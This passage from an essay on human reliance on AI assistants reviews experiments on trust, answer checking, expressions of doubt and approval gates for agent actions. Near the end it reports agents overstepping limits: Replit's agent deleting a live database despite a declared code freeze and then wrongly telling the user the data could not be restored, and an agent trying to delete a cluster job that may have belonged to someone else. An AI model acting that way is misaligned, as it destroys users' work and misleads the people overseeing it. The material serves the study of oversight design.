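People can also make many avoidable mistakes by trusting an AI too little. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with the AI's verdict shown in a short statement. Among those who saw no explanation, people who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 30% of the time, while people who were initially right kept their answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong.

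Participants seem to have mostly kept their own answers, whatever the AI told them. They followed wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 72% of cases in which participants resisted wrong advice as a sign that they could often recognise it. Participants' own answers were right only 55.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

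This cost them little in the experiment, because the researchers had selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. The AI's normal accuracy was 86%. If the same people had behaved the same way with an ordinary selection of reviews, and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have scored

0.477 + 0.383 × 0.296 + 0.078 × 0.719 ≈ 0.65.

The first term is the share of reviews that both the person and the AI get right. The second is the share that only the AI gets right, multiplied by relative AI reliance. The third is the share that only the person gets right, multiplied by relative self-reliance. People would have scored 86% by accepting every AI verdict, 21 percentage points more than by ignoring the AI.

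The form of the advice may be the main reason these people believed too little while the students believed too much. A brief verdict is easy to ignore and gives people nothing to evaluate. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some of the students got only a one-line statement of the supposed answer. On the last question, these hints persuaded 17% of people, while conversations persuaded 42%. On the earlier questions, without feedback, people who disagreed with a hint followed it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong, which is close to the pattern for the hotel reviews.

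If that is right, the same operator could make both mistakes. She might dismiss a drift alarm, which is only a line on a dashboard, and then believe whatever explanation the assistant gives for it. Moving operations into a chat window would then reduce underreliance and increase overreliance.

Conversation doesn't eliminate underreliance, though. In the same experiment, 19% of students who were wrong kept their answer after an accurate adviser had explained the right one. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often rely on AI too much or too little, and that explanations have rarely fixed this. Reducing one error can also worsen the other. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

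Accepting few of an AI's suggestions doesn't always mean relying on it too little. The developers in METR's trial rejected most of the AI's suggestions, and many of those rejections may have been correct.

### When an unchecked answer is good enough

Nobody can check everything, and someone who tried would lose most of the benefit of having an assistant. Whether to rely on an unchecked answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong, what an error would cost and how good the check is. Checking is worthwhile if

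(1 − p) × d × L > p × f × R + c,

where p is the chance that the answer is right, d the share of wrong answers that the check would catch, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. On the other side, f is the share of right answers that the check would reject by mistake, R the cost of such a rejection, and c the cost of the check itself. The difference between d and f is the gap from earlier in this section.

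Suppose the assistant recommends deploying a new diabetes model, and its recommendations of this kind are right 95% of the time. A bad deployment would take 100 hours to fix, a needless rejection would waste 5 hours, and a check takes 2 hours. The data scientist would catch 80% of bad recommendations and reject 10% of good ones. On average, his check saves 4 hours and uses about 2.5, including time lost to needless rejections, so it is worth doing. The clinician would also reject 10% of good recommendations but would catch only 20% of bad ones. Her check uses the same amount of time and saves only 1 hour, so she would do better to ask the data scientist. If the request is only to list yesterday's runs, an error might waste a few minutes, so neither should spend time checking the answer.

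The figures are invented, and harm to a patient doesn't convert neatly into hours. The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because it differs between tasks and an operator can learn it only from feedback. After a few weeks, the clinic's staff would have a good idea of how often the assistant starts the right run, but even after a year they might not know how often its explanations are right unless someone independently investigated a sample of them.

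## Designs that help people check an answer

One example dialogue that Fatouros and colleagues published for Swarm Agent contains a mistake that readers can find by adding up eight numbers. A user asks the assistant to compare a support vector machine and a decision tree that classify patients with diabetes. The assistant replies that the support vector machine is better on accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC. Under "Key insights", it adds that the support vector machine had fewer false positives and false negatives.

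The reply includes a confusion matrix for each model, which counts patients by true class and predicted class. The support vector machine's counts (49, 18, 15 and 51) add up to 133 patients, while the tree's (77, 34, 31 and 79) add up to 221. Those are 30% and 50% of the 442 patients in the dataset, so the two runs probably used different settings for test-set size. The support vector machine made 33 errors and the tree made 65, but at that rate the tree would have made about 39 errors on 133 patients.

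| | Support vector machine | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test set | 133 | 221 |
| Patients left for training | 309 | 221 |
| False positives | 18 of 67 (27%) | 34 of 111 (31%) |
| Missed cases | 15 of 66 (23%) | 31 of 110 (28%) |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 0.752 (0.68 to 0.83) | 0.706 (0.65 to 0.77) |
| AUC in the assistant's reply | 0.842 | 0.708 |
| AUC from yes-or-no predictions alone | 0.752 | 0.706 |

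The support vector machine still has the lower error rates, so it may well be the better model. But it also had 40% more patients to learn from, and the gap in accuracy is only 0.046. If the two test sets were independent, the standard error of that gap would be

√(0.752 × 0.248 / 133 + 0.706 × 0.294 / 221) ≈ 0.048.

Two equally good models would differ by this much or more about a third of the time. (The test sets probably share some patients, which would make the true standard error a little smaller.)

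The gap in AUC looks much more convincing, at 0.134. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, with ties counting as half. If a model outputs only yes or no, many pairs are ties, and the formula reduces to

AUC = (recall + specificity) / 2,

where specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly clears. For the tree this gives 0.706, almost exactly the 0.708 in the reply. The tree was therefore probably giving almost nothing but yes-or-no answers, as decision trees do when nothing limits their growth. On yes-or-no predictions alone, the support vector machine's lead shrinks to 0.046. Its ability to rank patients is a real advantage if the clinic wants a risk score, but a smaller tree could probably rank them to some extent too.

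The clinic's three people would notice different things. The clinician might see that half the patients in both test sets have the outcome, far more than among the patients she sees. If only one patient in ten had it, about 24% of the support vector machine's warnings would be correct, down from 74%. The data scientist would probably ask how many patients were in each test set, and might wonder why the tree's AUC is so close to its accuracy. The platform engineer may not know what AUC means, but she could open the two run records and see that a setting differs.

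The interface could have made all of this much easier by showing the number of patients beside each result, giving errors as rates, adding a range to each accuracy figure and listing any settings that differed between the runs. It could also have offered to test both models on the same patients. A program without a language model could do most of this from the stored results. Researchers have tested more general designs for helping people check answers, though mostly in data analysis and quiz-like tasks.

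### Splitting the work into steps that people can edit

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) began with a study of 15 people analysing data with ChatGPT. They wrote 301 prompts, 36 of which corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made. People lost track of its earlier assumptions, and several wanted an undo button.

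The researchers then built two tools that display the language model's assumptions before any code runs. Stepwise divides a task into small goals. For each goal, it lists some assumptions about the data and the action that follows from each. The user can edit these before the tool writes and runs the code for that goal. Phasewise handles the whole task at once. The user edits the assumptions about every relevant column, then a plan, and then the code. The researchers also built a plain chat tool for comparison, which attempted the entire task and took follow-up requests.

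Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python each did six tasks, two with each of three tools. The researchers had chosen and altered the datasets so that the AI failed in all ten trial runs on each tool. In one task, participants had to find the five best-rated Nivea products, and the AI left out the brand's sub-brands. Participants knew they were supposed to find the AI's mistakes.

| | Plain chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
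|---|---|---|---|
| Times people called a task finished with an error left in it | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time for a completed task | 9 min 3 s | 10 min 58 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Tasks never completed correctly | 1 | 2 | 4 |

People felt significantly more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise, and found it easier to check the AI's work and fix its mistakes. The differences in time and in missed errors were not significant. A fall from 13 missed errors to 8 would be useful if real, and 36 tasks per tool could easily be too few to detect it. But even these experienced analysts, who had good reason to be suspicious, wrongly declared 31 of 108 tasks finished.

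Both tools had drawbacks. Phasewise put so much on the screen that people felt significantly more overwhelmed than with plain chat. Stepwise didn't show what was coming next, and going back to edit an early step erased later edits. One participant felt less need to check the final result after inspecting each step, which is risky when the steps look fine but don't fit together. Some people preferred chat because they could see a result sooner. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could attempt the whole task first and then let the user go through it in detail.

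An editable list of assumptions also has two weaknesses. The language model writes the list, so it may leave out assumptions that it made implicitly. In the Swarm Agent comparison, the crucial assumption was that both models had been given the same test, and an assistant that compares raw error counts might not list it. The language model also sometimes ignored people's edits. A clinician could correct the unit for glucose, see the correction in the list, and still get a model trained on the wrong unit.

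All participants in this study were experienced, so it can't show how beginners would do. Huang and colleagues found that professional developers already tend to split up their work, so beginners seem likely to gain more from a tool that does the splitting for them. But beginners may skip the list of assumptions, as some of CoAutoML's users did. They are also less likely to recognise a wrong assumption unless it concerns something they know, such as the patients.

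### Putting the evidence beside the answer

A tool can give people the materials to investigate a finished answer instead of asking them to approve each step. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) built a display that put the AI's explanation and code next to the original data, the result, and the tables produced along the way. Users could sort and filter the tables and see a summary of each column, but they couldn't ask the AI anything further.

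The researchers asked 22 employees of a large software company to judge analyses that an AI had produced for an imaginary intern. Most of the analyses contained an error. In 41 of the 52 checks, people started by using the AI's explanation or code to follow what it had done. On 17 of the 31 occasions when someone noticed a possible problem but had not yet confirmed it, they went on to examine the data tables.

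Many useful checks were simple. One person wanted to see whether a column of percentages added up to 100. Another spotted an error in a list of profitable Bollywood films because *Jurassic World* was on it, which took no knowledge of code. A clinician who notices a glucose of 7 among readings above 100 is making the same kind of check, but she can do so only if the display includes individual values. Swarm Agent's reply about the two models contained only totals and averages.

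People's backgrounds affected where they looked. Some software engineers went straight to the code, while people used to spreadsheets and financial records tended to examine the tables. Not knowing Python wasn't always an obstacle. One participant worked out how to do the analysis in SQL, a language for querying databases, and compared those steps with the AI's explanation and code comments. Others said that not understanding the code made them less confident, and two of them preferred the written explanation for that reason. This is worrying because the explanation is the part a language model can most easily get wrong without anything failing to run.

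Two analysts accepted wrong answers after relying on the AI's account of its own work. One of them used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should look like, and found that the result matched. The match proved only that the AI had done what it said it did. A better check would start from the user's question, or from a few records the user had worked through by hand.

Gu and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the extra tables led to more correct judgements. The main part of each session lasted about 40 minutes, or roughly 17 minutes per analysis, including time spent thinking aloud. An operator who asks 20 questions a day couldn't check them all this way. Some participants also distrusted the data summaries because they didn't know how the tool had made them.

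Links to outside sources are a lighter form of evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Few designs in this field do both. They expect no such benefit from junk sources or broken links. In machine-learning operations, the equivalent is a link to the run record, log line or table from which the assistant took a number. A link to the decision tree's run would have led straight to its settings.

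However, people may not follow the links. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people received answers from a fictional AI search engine, with links to web pages. They opened at least one link for only about a third of the answers, though they said they had used the linked sources for about two-thirds. One participant assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. A platform should therefore show the relevant line of the log in the reply itself and link to the rest.

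### Saying how sure the assistant is

That experiment mainly tested whether an assistant should express doubt. Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most of them wouldn't know the answers to. Some people saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. For others, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but". Another group had no AI. Everyone could search the web, and the AI answered four of the eight questions correctly.

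| | Share of final answers that were right |
|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

People's answers improved significantly when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. Impersonal doubt led to a smaller gain that could easily have been chance. People who saw first-person doubt also became less willing to use the system again. The group with no AI did best, largely because this AI was wrong half the time. People with AI may also have done worse because they searched less. They reported searching the web for about 19% of the questions, compared with about 93% for people without AI.

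The researchers assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so these carried no information about which answers were wrong. They helped by making people more careful in general. Among people who saw first-person doubt, accuracy on the AI's wrong answers was 8.4 percentage points higher when the answer included such a phrase, but accuracy on its right answers was 3.0 points lower. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, random doubt is worthwhile when

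(1 − p) × 8.4 > p × 3.0,

or when p is below about 74%. These differences are rough estimates, and the formula ignores that some errors cost more than others. Still, a current assistant is probably right more often than that on routine requests, and hedging at random would do more harm than good. The doubt has to appear mostly on the answers that deserve it.

The exact phrase that introduces an answer also affects how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". People relied on "fairly sure" more often than "pretty sure", though a developer might treat the two as equivalent. Using a few fixed phrases, each tied to a measured success rate, would be safer than letting the language model generate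 its own.

Tying a phrase to a success rate requires knowing how often answers of that kind are right. *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for cloud incidents, such as a service that stops responding after an update. Diagnosing such an incident is similar to working out why a pipeline failed, which a user might ask an assistant to do. GPT-4's diagnoses were right only 43.4% of the time, and engineers couldn't easily tell the right ones from the wrong ones by reading them.

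Their method uses a separate set of calls to a language model to judge each diagnosis:

1. A search program finds past incidents with similar descriptions, about 15 on average, along with their confirmed causes.
2. The model considers several times whether these past incidents are enough to judge the new one. The share of "yes" answers measures how strong the evidence is.
3. The model scores the proposed diagnosis against the past incidents, again several times.
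4. A program converts the two scores into a confidence level, using 2,000 other incidents to learn how often diagnoses with similar scores were right.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers sorted diagnoses into groups with similar confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (n_g / n) × |a_g − c_g|,

where n_g is the number of diagnoses in a group, n the total, a_g the share in the group that were right and c_g their average confidence. For GPT-4's diagnoses, the full method had an error of 0.082. Leaving out step 2 raised it to 0.157. Using the score from step 3 directly as a confidence level gave 0.261. Asking whether there is enough evidence to judge seems to be a valuable step, because otherwise the model scored diagnoses confidently even when it knew too little to assess them.

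A low calibration error isn't enough to make confidence useful. A program that gave every diagnosis a confidence of 43.4% would have an error close to zero, but its scores wouldn't help the engineer decide which diagnoses to believe. Better evidence for the method comes from human reviewers, who looked at the diagnoses with at least 80% confidence and judged 86% of them to be clearly or very similar to the true cause. For most of the other results, GPT-4 graded the diagnoses, so those results also depend on how well it graded.

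The method's main drawback is that it needs a large archive of past incidents. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 98,000, while a clinic might have a dozen failed runs with a confirmed cause. A company that runs the platform for many customers could pool their incidents. A clinic working alone could at least have the assistant report whether it found a similar past case, which is more informative than a statement of confidence such as "I'm fairly sure".

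The researchers tested their scores on records, not on engineers making decisions, and Kim and colleagues chose questions that participants probably couldn't answer unaided. Neither experiment shows how experts and beginners differ in their use of uncertainty. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people correct it, so a clinician would probably need the message to include a step she can take, such as asking the data scientist.

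### Thinking before seeing the answer

People who see an answer straight away may never form an opinion of their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to prevent this, which they call cognitive forcing. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

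In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. One of these versions also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. In the forcing versions, people had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants were members of the public, and the table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to replace.

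| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing people to think more carefully more than tripled their success rate, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestions. The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly, so a designer could reasonably choose the one people find least annoying.

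The overall scores were almost the same with and without forcing, so forcing must have led people to give fewer right answers when the AI was right. The AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, so success on those must have been about 72% without forcing and 67% with it. By the same reasoning as for random doubt, forcing would raise the overall score only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. That threshold is imprecise, because changing the difference between the overall scores by one percentage point would move it considerably. It is also based on counting all errors as equally bad, so forcing could be worthwhile even with a much more reliable assistant when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

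People rated the forcing versions as more complex, and they tended to prefer and trust the versions in which they did worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the most useful feature.

Buçinca and colleagues compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't, rather than experts with beginners. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped both groups find the ingredient to replace. Only those who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which also included choosing the best substitute. A clinic therefore can't assume a forced pause will help everyone equally.

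More recent evidence suggests that answering first does little to protect people from a persuasive assistant. In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered before talking to the adviser, but many still gave up correct answers they had been almost certain of. Cognitive forcing may therefore work less well in chat, where the assistant can argue with the user, than it did with a static list of suggested ingredients.

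It also depends on asking people something they can answer. A clinician who has no idea why accuracy fell will gain little from guessing. But she could say which of five patients she expects the new model to flag, then compare her list with the model's, much as CoAutoML's users did with their test cases. The data scientist could write down the cause he suspects before he reads the assistant's diagnosis, and the engineer could list which services she expects a restart to affect.

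### Whether explanations help

Much of the evidence suggests that explanations don't help people judge an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers. Kim and colleagues and Buçinca and colleagues both cite earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance or increased it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence without evaluating its content.

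Their own results are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the suggestion, because everyone who saw a suggestion also saw an explanation, at once or after a delay. These people found the right ingredient on only 8% of the meals where the AI was wrong, compared with 49% for people who had no AI.

Defenders of explanations can reply that most explanations don't make answers easier to check. People would use one that let them find an error in ten seconds, because checking would take so little effort. A good explanation makes checking easier or helps people catch a larger share of wrong answers. An explanation that only gives reasons to believe the answer does neither. This reply fits the finding that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. It also fits another result from the 2025 study, that people relied less on wrong answers when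 the explanations contradicted themselves. Readers can spot a contradiction without any outside knowledge.

The meal experiment suggests that the reply is incomplete. Next to the photograph, the explanation listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. To catch the AI's mistake, people only had to notice that something on the plate was missing from the list, yet those who saw the list immediately hardly ever got the right answer. They had no particular reason to look for an omission, and the suggested substitutes gave them something else to think about.

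Swarm Agent's comparison has the same weakness. Its "Key insights" give reasons to believe that the support vector machine is better, but one of them relies on an unfair count. Readers can discover this from the confusion matrices just above, but only if they think to add up the numbers. A more useful explanation would start with the totals, 133 test patients for one model and 221 for the other, and include an offer to test both models on the same patients before anyone chooses between them.

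## Approving actions before they run

An operator who believes a wrong answer may still find the mistake before it does any harm, but once the assistant has acted on the answer, it may be too late. Many platforms therefore have approval gates, which hold an action until a person permits it. A gate helps only if that person can tell a bad action from a good one and is still paying attention when a bad one arrives.

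### Reversibility and reach

How much protection an action needs depends mainly on whether the clinic could undo it and how many people or systems it would affect.

| Action | Can the clinic undo it? | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a run's logs | There is nothing to undo | Usually only the person asking |
| Starting a training run | It can stop the run but not recover the computing time | The budget, and anyone waiting for the same machines |
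| Overwriting a dataset | Only if the storage keeps earlier versions | Every pipeline that reads the dataset |
| Promoting a model to production | It can restore the old model but not the decisions doctors have already made | Patients and staff |
| Deleting shared storage | Only from a separate backup | Everyone who uses the storage |

Which actions are riskiest can depend on the platform. Overwriting a dataset matters little if the old version is easy to restore, but may be worse than a bad deployment if it isn't. An action's name can also be misleading. Starting a pipeline run, for example, also deploys the new model if the pipeline's last step does so automatically.

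*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents always ask before irreversible actions and generally not ask before reading. It also lists cost, novelty and doubt about what the user wants as reasons to ask. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a ladder of autonomy for agents that run networks and cloud services. Each step up gives the agent more tools for changing things, along with gates it can't bypass. In their review, they found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations, where mistakes do more damage.

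### When asking is worth the time

The earlier rule for checking an answer also works for approvals. If we ignore the cost of refusing good actions by mistake, asking is worthwhile when

p × L × d > c,

where p is now the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of asking.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing eight hours of work, and a review takes 30 seconds. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the expected loss is 288 seconds. The review saves time on average only if d, the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, is greater than 30/288, or about 0.104.

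Deleting shared storage might have only a 0.1% chance of causing harm, but the loss could be 500 hours. The expected loss is 1,800 seconds, so a 30-second review is worth the time even if the reviewer catches only one harmful deletion in 60. But the other 59 would still go ahead, so the clinic also needs protection that doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly compares acting, asking and staying silent. But before any calculation, it requires that an agent that doesn't know whether it has authorization not act, though the agent may ask for it. This seems right for a clinic, where an assistant shouldn't send patients' records to an outside service just because the expected loss is small.

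### Plans, dry runs, limits and rollback

Asking the reviewer to approve every action gives them the most chances to stop a mistake but takes the most time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the alternative of approving a whole plan. The data scientist might approve a plan to load last month's records, retrain the model, test it, and deploy it if sensitivity hasn't fallen. One review then covers many steps, which lowers c. However, a plan can't cover what the assistant hasn't discovered yet. If the assistant discovers the change in glucose units while loading the records, nobody has approved a way to handle it.

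As a compromise, the user can approve the plan and then have the agent stop for confirmation at a few important points. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points reduced task completion time by about 14%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Approval can therefore save time if the user catches a mistake before the agent builds on it.

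A dry run shows what a command would change without making the changes. This can raise d considerably, because the reviewer sees consequences instead of a command. Replit, whose agent builds web applications, now flags database changes that could remove data, and lets users test their application on a copy of the live database with the changes applied. A dry run of a training job is less informative, because it can show which data, settings and machines the job will use but not whether the model will be any good.

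Spending limits and rollback reduce L, the loss when a harmful action gets through. Administrators can set budgets for the assistant described in Databricks' *Genie Code*, which should stop a runaway search through thousands of model settings. But deploying a bad diabetes model takes almost no computing, so a budget wouldn't prevent it. Rollback would limit the damage if someone noticed quickly, but it works only if the clinic has kept everything it needs to restore, including the old data-cleaning code, and has tested restoring it.

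### What current assistants ask about

Swarm Agent, the 2025 demonstration, had no documented confirmation step. Current products have one, but they differ greatly in which actions need a person's approval. Genie Code is an assistant for data and machine-learning work on Databricks, and CoCo is an agent for Snowflake's data platform. Kubeflow now has its own server that lets chat agents start and manage training jobs. The table summarises the makers' documentation.

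| | Genie Code | CoCo | Kubeflow's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default setting | A classifier approves or blocks each action | Asks before running SQL, terminal commands and other tools | Read-only access |
| Starting a job | Runs jobs the user has referred to | Asks, unless the user has already allowed it | Shows a preview, then needs confirmation |
| Deleting something the user named | Goes ahead | Asks, unless the user has already allowed it | Shows a preview, then needs confirmation |
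| Deploying to production | Blocks it if it goes beyond the request | Asks, as for other commands | Has no tool for this yet |

According to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*, the classifier bases its decisions on the user's intent, so it allows the assistant to drop a table the user asks for by name but blocks it from dropping one the user never mentioned. This makes sense for someone who knows which table they mean, but it doesn't protect a clinician who names the wrong one. Automatic approval is on by default for new users, and Databricks labels it as recommended, but also warns that it is not a security boundary and advises keeping it off for production data.

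Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes prompts that let users of the CoCo agent allow a tool once, for the session or always. An approval for SQL applies only to the statement the user saw, so permission to delete rows from one table doesn't extend to another. CoCo may also ask again about a stored procedure, a saved set of database commands, because it can't always tell what the procedure does. Users can switch to an automatic mode or turn off nearly all the prompts, but an administrator can block them from turning the prompts off.

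Kubeflow's *Introducing Kubeflow MCP* shows a user asking an agent to train a language model. The agent first calls the training function with a setting called "confirmed" switched off, which returns a full description of the job. When the user approves, the agent repeats the call with the setting on. Kubeflow's *MCP Server* documentation requires this two-step process for every tool that changes something. But the agent sets "confirmed" itself, and *Introducing Kubeflow MCP* doesn't describe a separate check that a person agreed. An agent that mistook a comment for approval could confirm its own request, unless the chat program also asks the user.

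The two products differ most when work runs unattended. Snowflake recommends leaving its normal prompts on overnight, even though an automation will stall if it reaches an action that nobody has approved. In scheduled jobs that use Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs*, users can't turn off automatic approval. The clinic would have to restrict the data and systems that such a job can reach, and may also want to limit who can approve a deployment.

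### What an attentive reviewer catches

Many approval prompts show only a single command, which may not be enough to judge it by. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and only the file's history makes the action wrong. A request to deploy version 7 of the diabetes model would have the same problem if version 7 had been trained on data with mixed glucose units.

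The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. The most elaborate prompt repeated the user's original restriction and explained in a sentence or two what the pending action would do, given the earlier steps. In the invoice example, it stated that the attachment came from the raw rows.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
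|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original restriction and full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a summary of consequences | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary's advantage over the full log could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from about 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more.

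More informative prompts also led people to refuse more harmless requests, which matters when harmful ones are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful, and each would lose eight hours if approved. At the rates in the table, people shown the summary would refuse about three more of the harmful requests than people shown the short description, saving about 25 hours. They would also spend nearly five more hours reading and refuse about 58 more harmless requests. The summary would still be the better choice if each needless refusal wasted less than about 20 minutes.

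However, half the requests in the experiment were harmful, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. An operator who sees one harmful request in a hundred would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful ones.

### How approval fatigue weakens a gate

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. It describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% figure doesn't prove this has happened, because a perfect reviewer would accept 95% of requests if 19 in 20 were harmless. To tell careful users from careless ones, we would need to know how many of the harmful requests they accepted.

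Other evidence suggests that many people don't read the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

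Fatigue lowers d in the rule. Suppose a reviewer catches 45% of harmful actions when he reads the prompt and none when he clicks without reading. If he reads one prompt in five, he catches 9%, which is below the threshold of about 10% in the eight-hour example. Clicking without reading takes less than 30 seconds, but it still interrupts him and delays the assistant.

In a case from Anthropic's internal records, a user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. A tired user asked to approve the deletion would probably do so, because he did ask to cancel a job and the name looks about right. An approval prompt that gave the job's owner and start time would make the mistake much easier to see.

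Unnecessary prompts can also make the necessary ones less effective. Suppose 20 routine prompts a day reduce the chance of catching a bad deployment from 60% to 40%. If there is one deployment a day, with a 5% chance of being bad, and a bad one wastes 100 hours unless it is caught, then an extra hour is lost each day on average because of the routine prompts (0.05 × 0.2 × 100). The simple rule leaves out this loss because it is applied to each prompt separately. Products increasingly use automated review to reduce the number of prompts, but it lets some harmful actions through and doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

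People who see fewer prompts don't necessarily judge them better, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately and let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. This group saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but let through about 60% of the seven.

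Most of these people had decided little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved by hand 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't show why their approval rate was higher. They may have assumed that their rules already covered the risky cases. For the clinic, a rule that the assistant may never delete shared storage would probably be more useful than another "ask" rule.

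### A trading agent with and without approval

One recent deployment used an approval gate and then removed it. Zhang (2026), in *AllPath*, describes a personal agent that trades simulated money at live market prices. Each night it reviews its day and proposes changes to its trading strategies. Checks in code ensure that a change is in the right form and doesn't give the agent more authority, but they can't determine whether the change is a good idea.

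For the first two and a half weeks in August 2026, the operator had to approve each of these nightly changes. He approved four and rejected two, with a median delay of 8.8 hours. One approved change fixed a serious error that the agent had noticed. A limit used percentages where the rest of the strategy used decimals, so the limit had no effect. The two rejected changes would have bought more shares after a price rise. They passed every program check, but the operator thought prices would fall again.

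For the next five weeks, the nightly changes took effect without approval. The system applied 56 revisions, each within about two minutes, and the program checks rejected none. The revisions added 19 rules, and the operator removed 11 of them, a median of eight days after the agent added them.

The operator may have removed some of the agent's new rules for reasons other than quality, such as reorganising a strategy, so the removals don't show that more than half of the rules were bad. Four of the 11 removals were of a single idea that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night. The earlier rejection rate of two in six is too imprecise for comparison, since the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 78%. The market also changed between the two periods, and the operator was the paper's first author.

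This single deployment shows that a person can reject changes that pass every automatic check. It also suggests that some of the human review happened later once the gate was gone. Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. An eight-day delay is tolerable for rules that the operator can remove from a simulated account. At the clinic, doctors could act on a bad model's predictions during those eight days, and a review a week after someone deletes the only copy of a dataset can't restore it.

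### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and no developer. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

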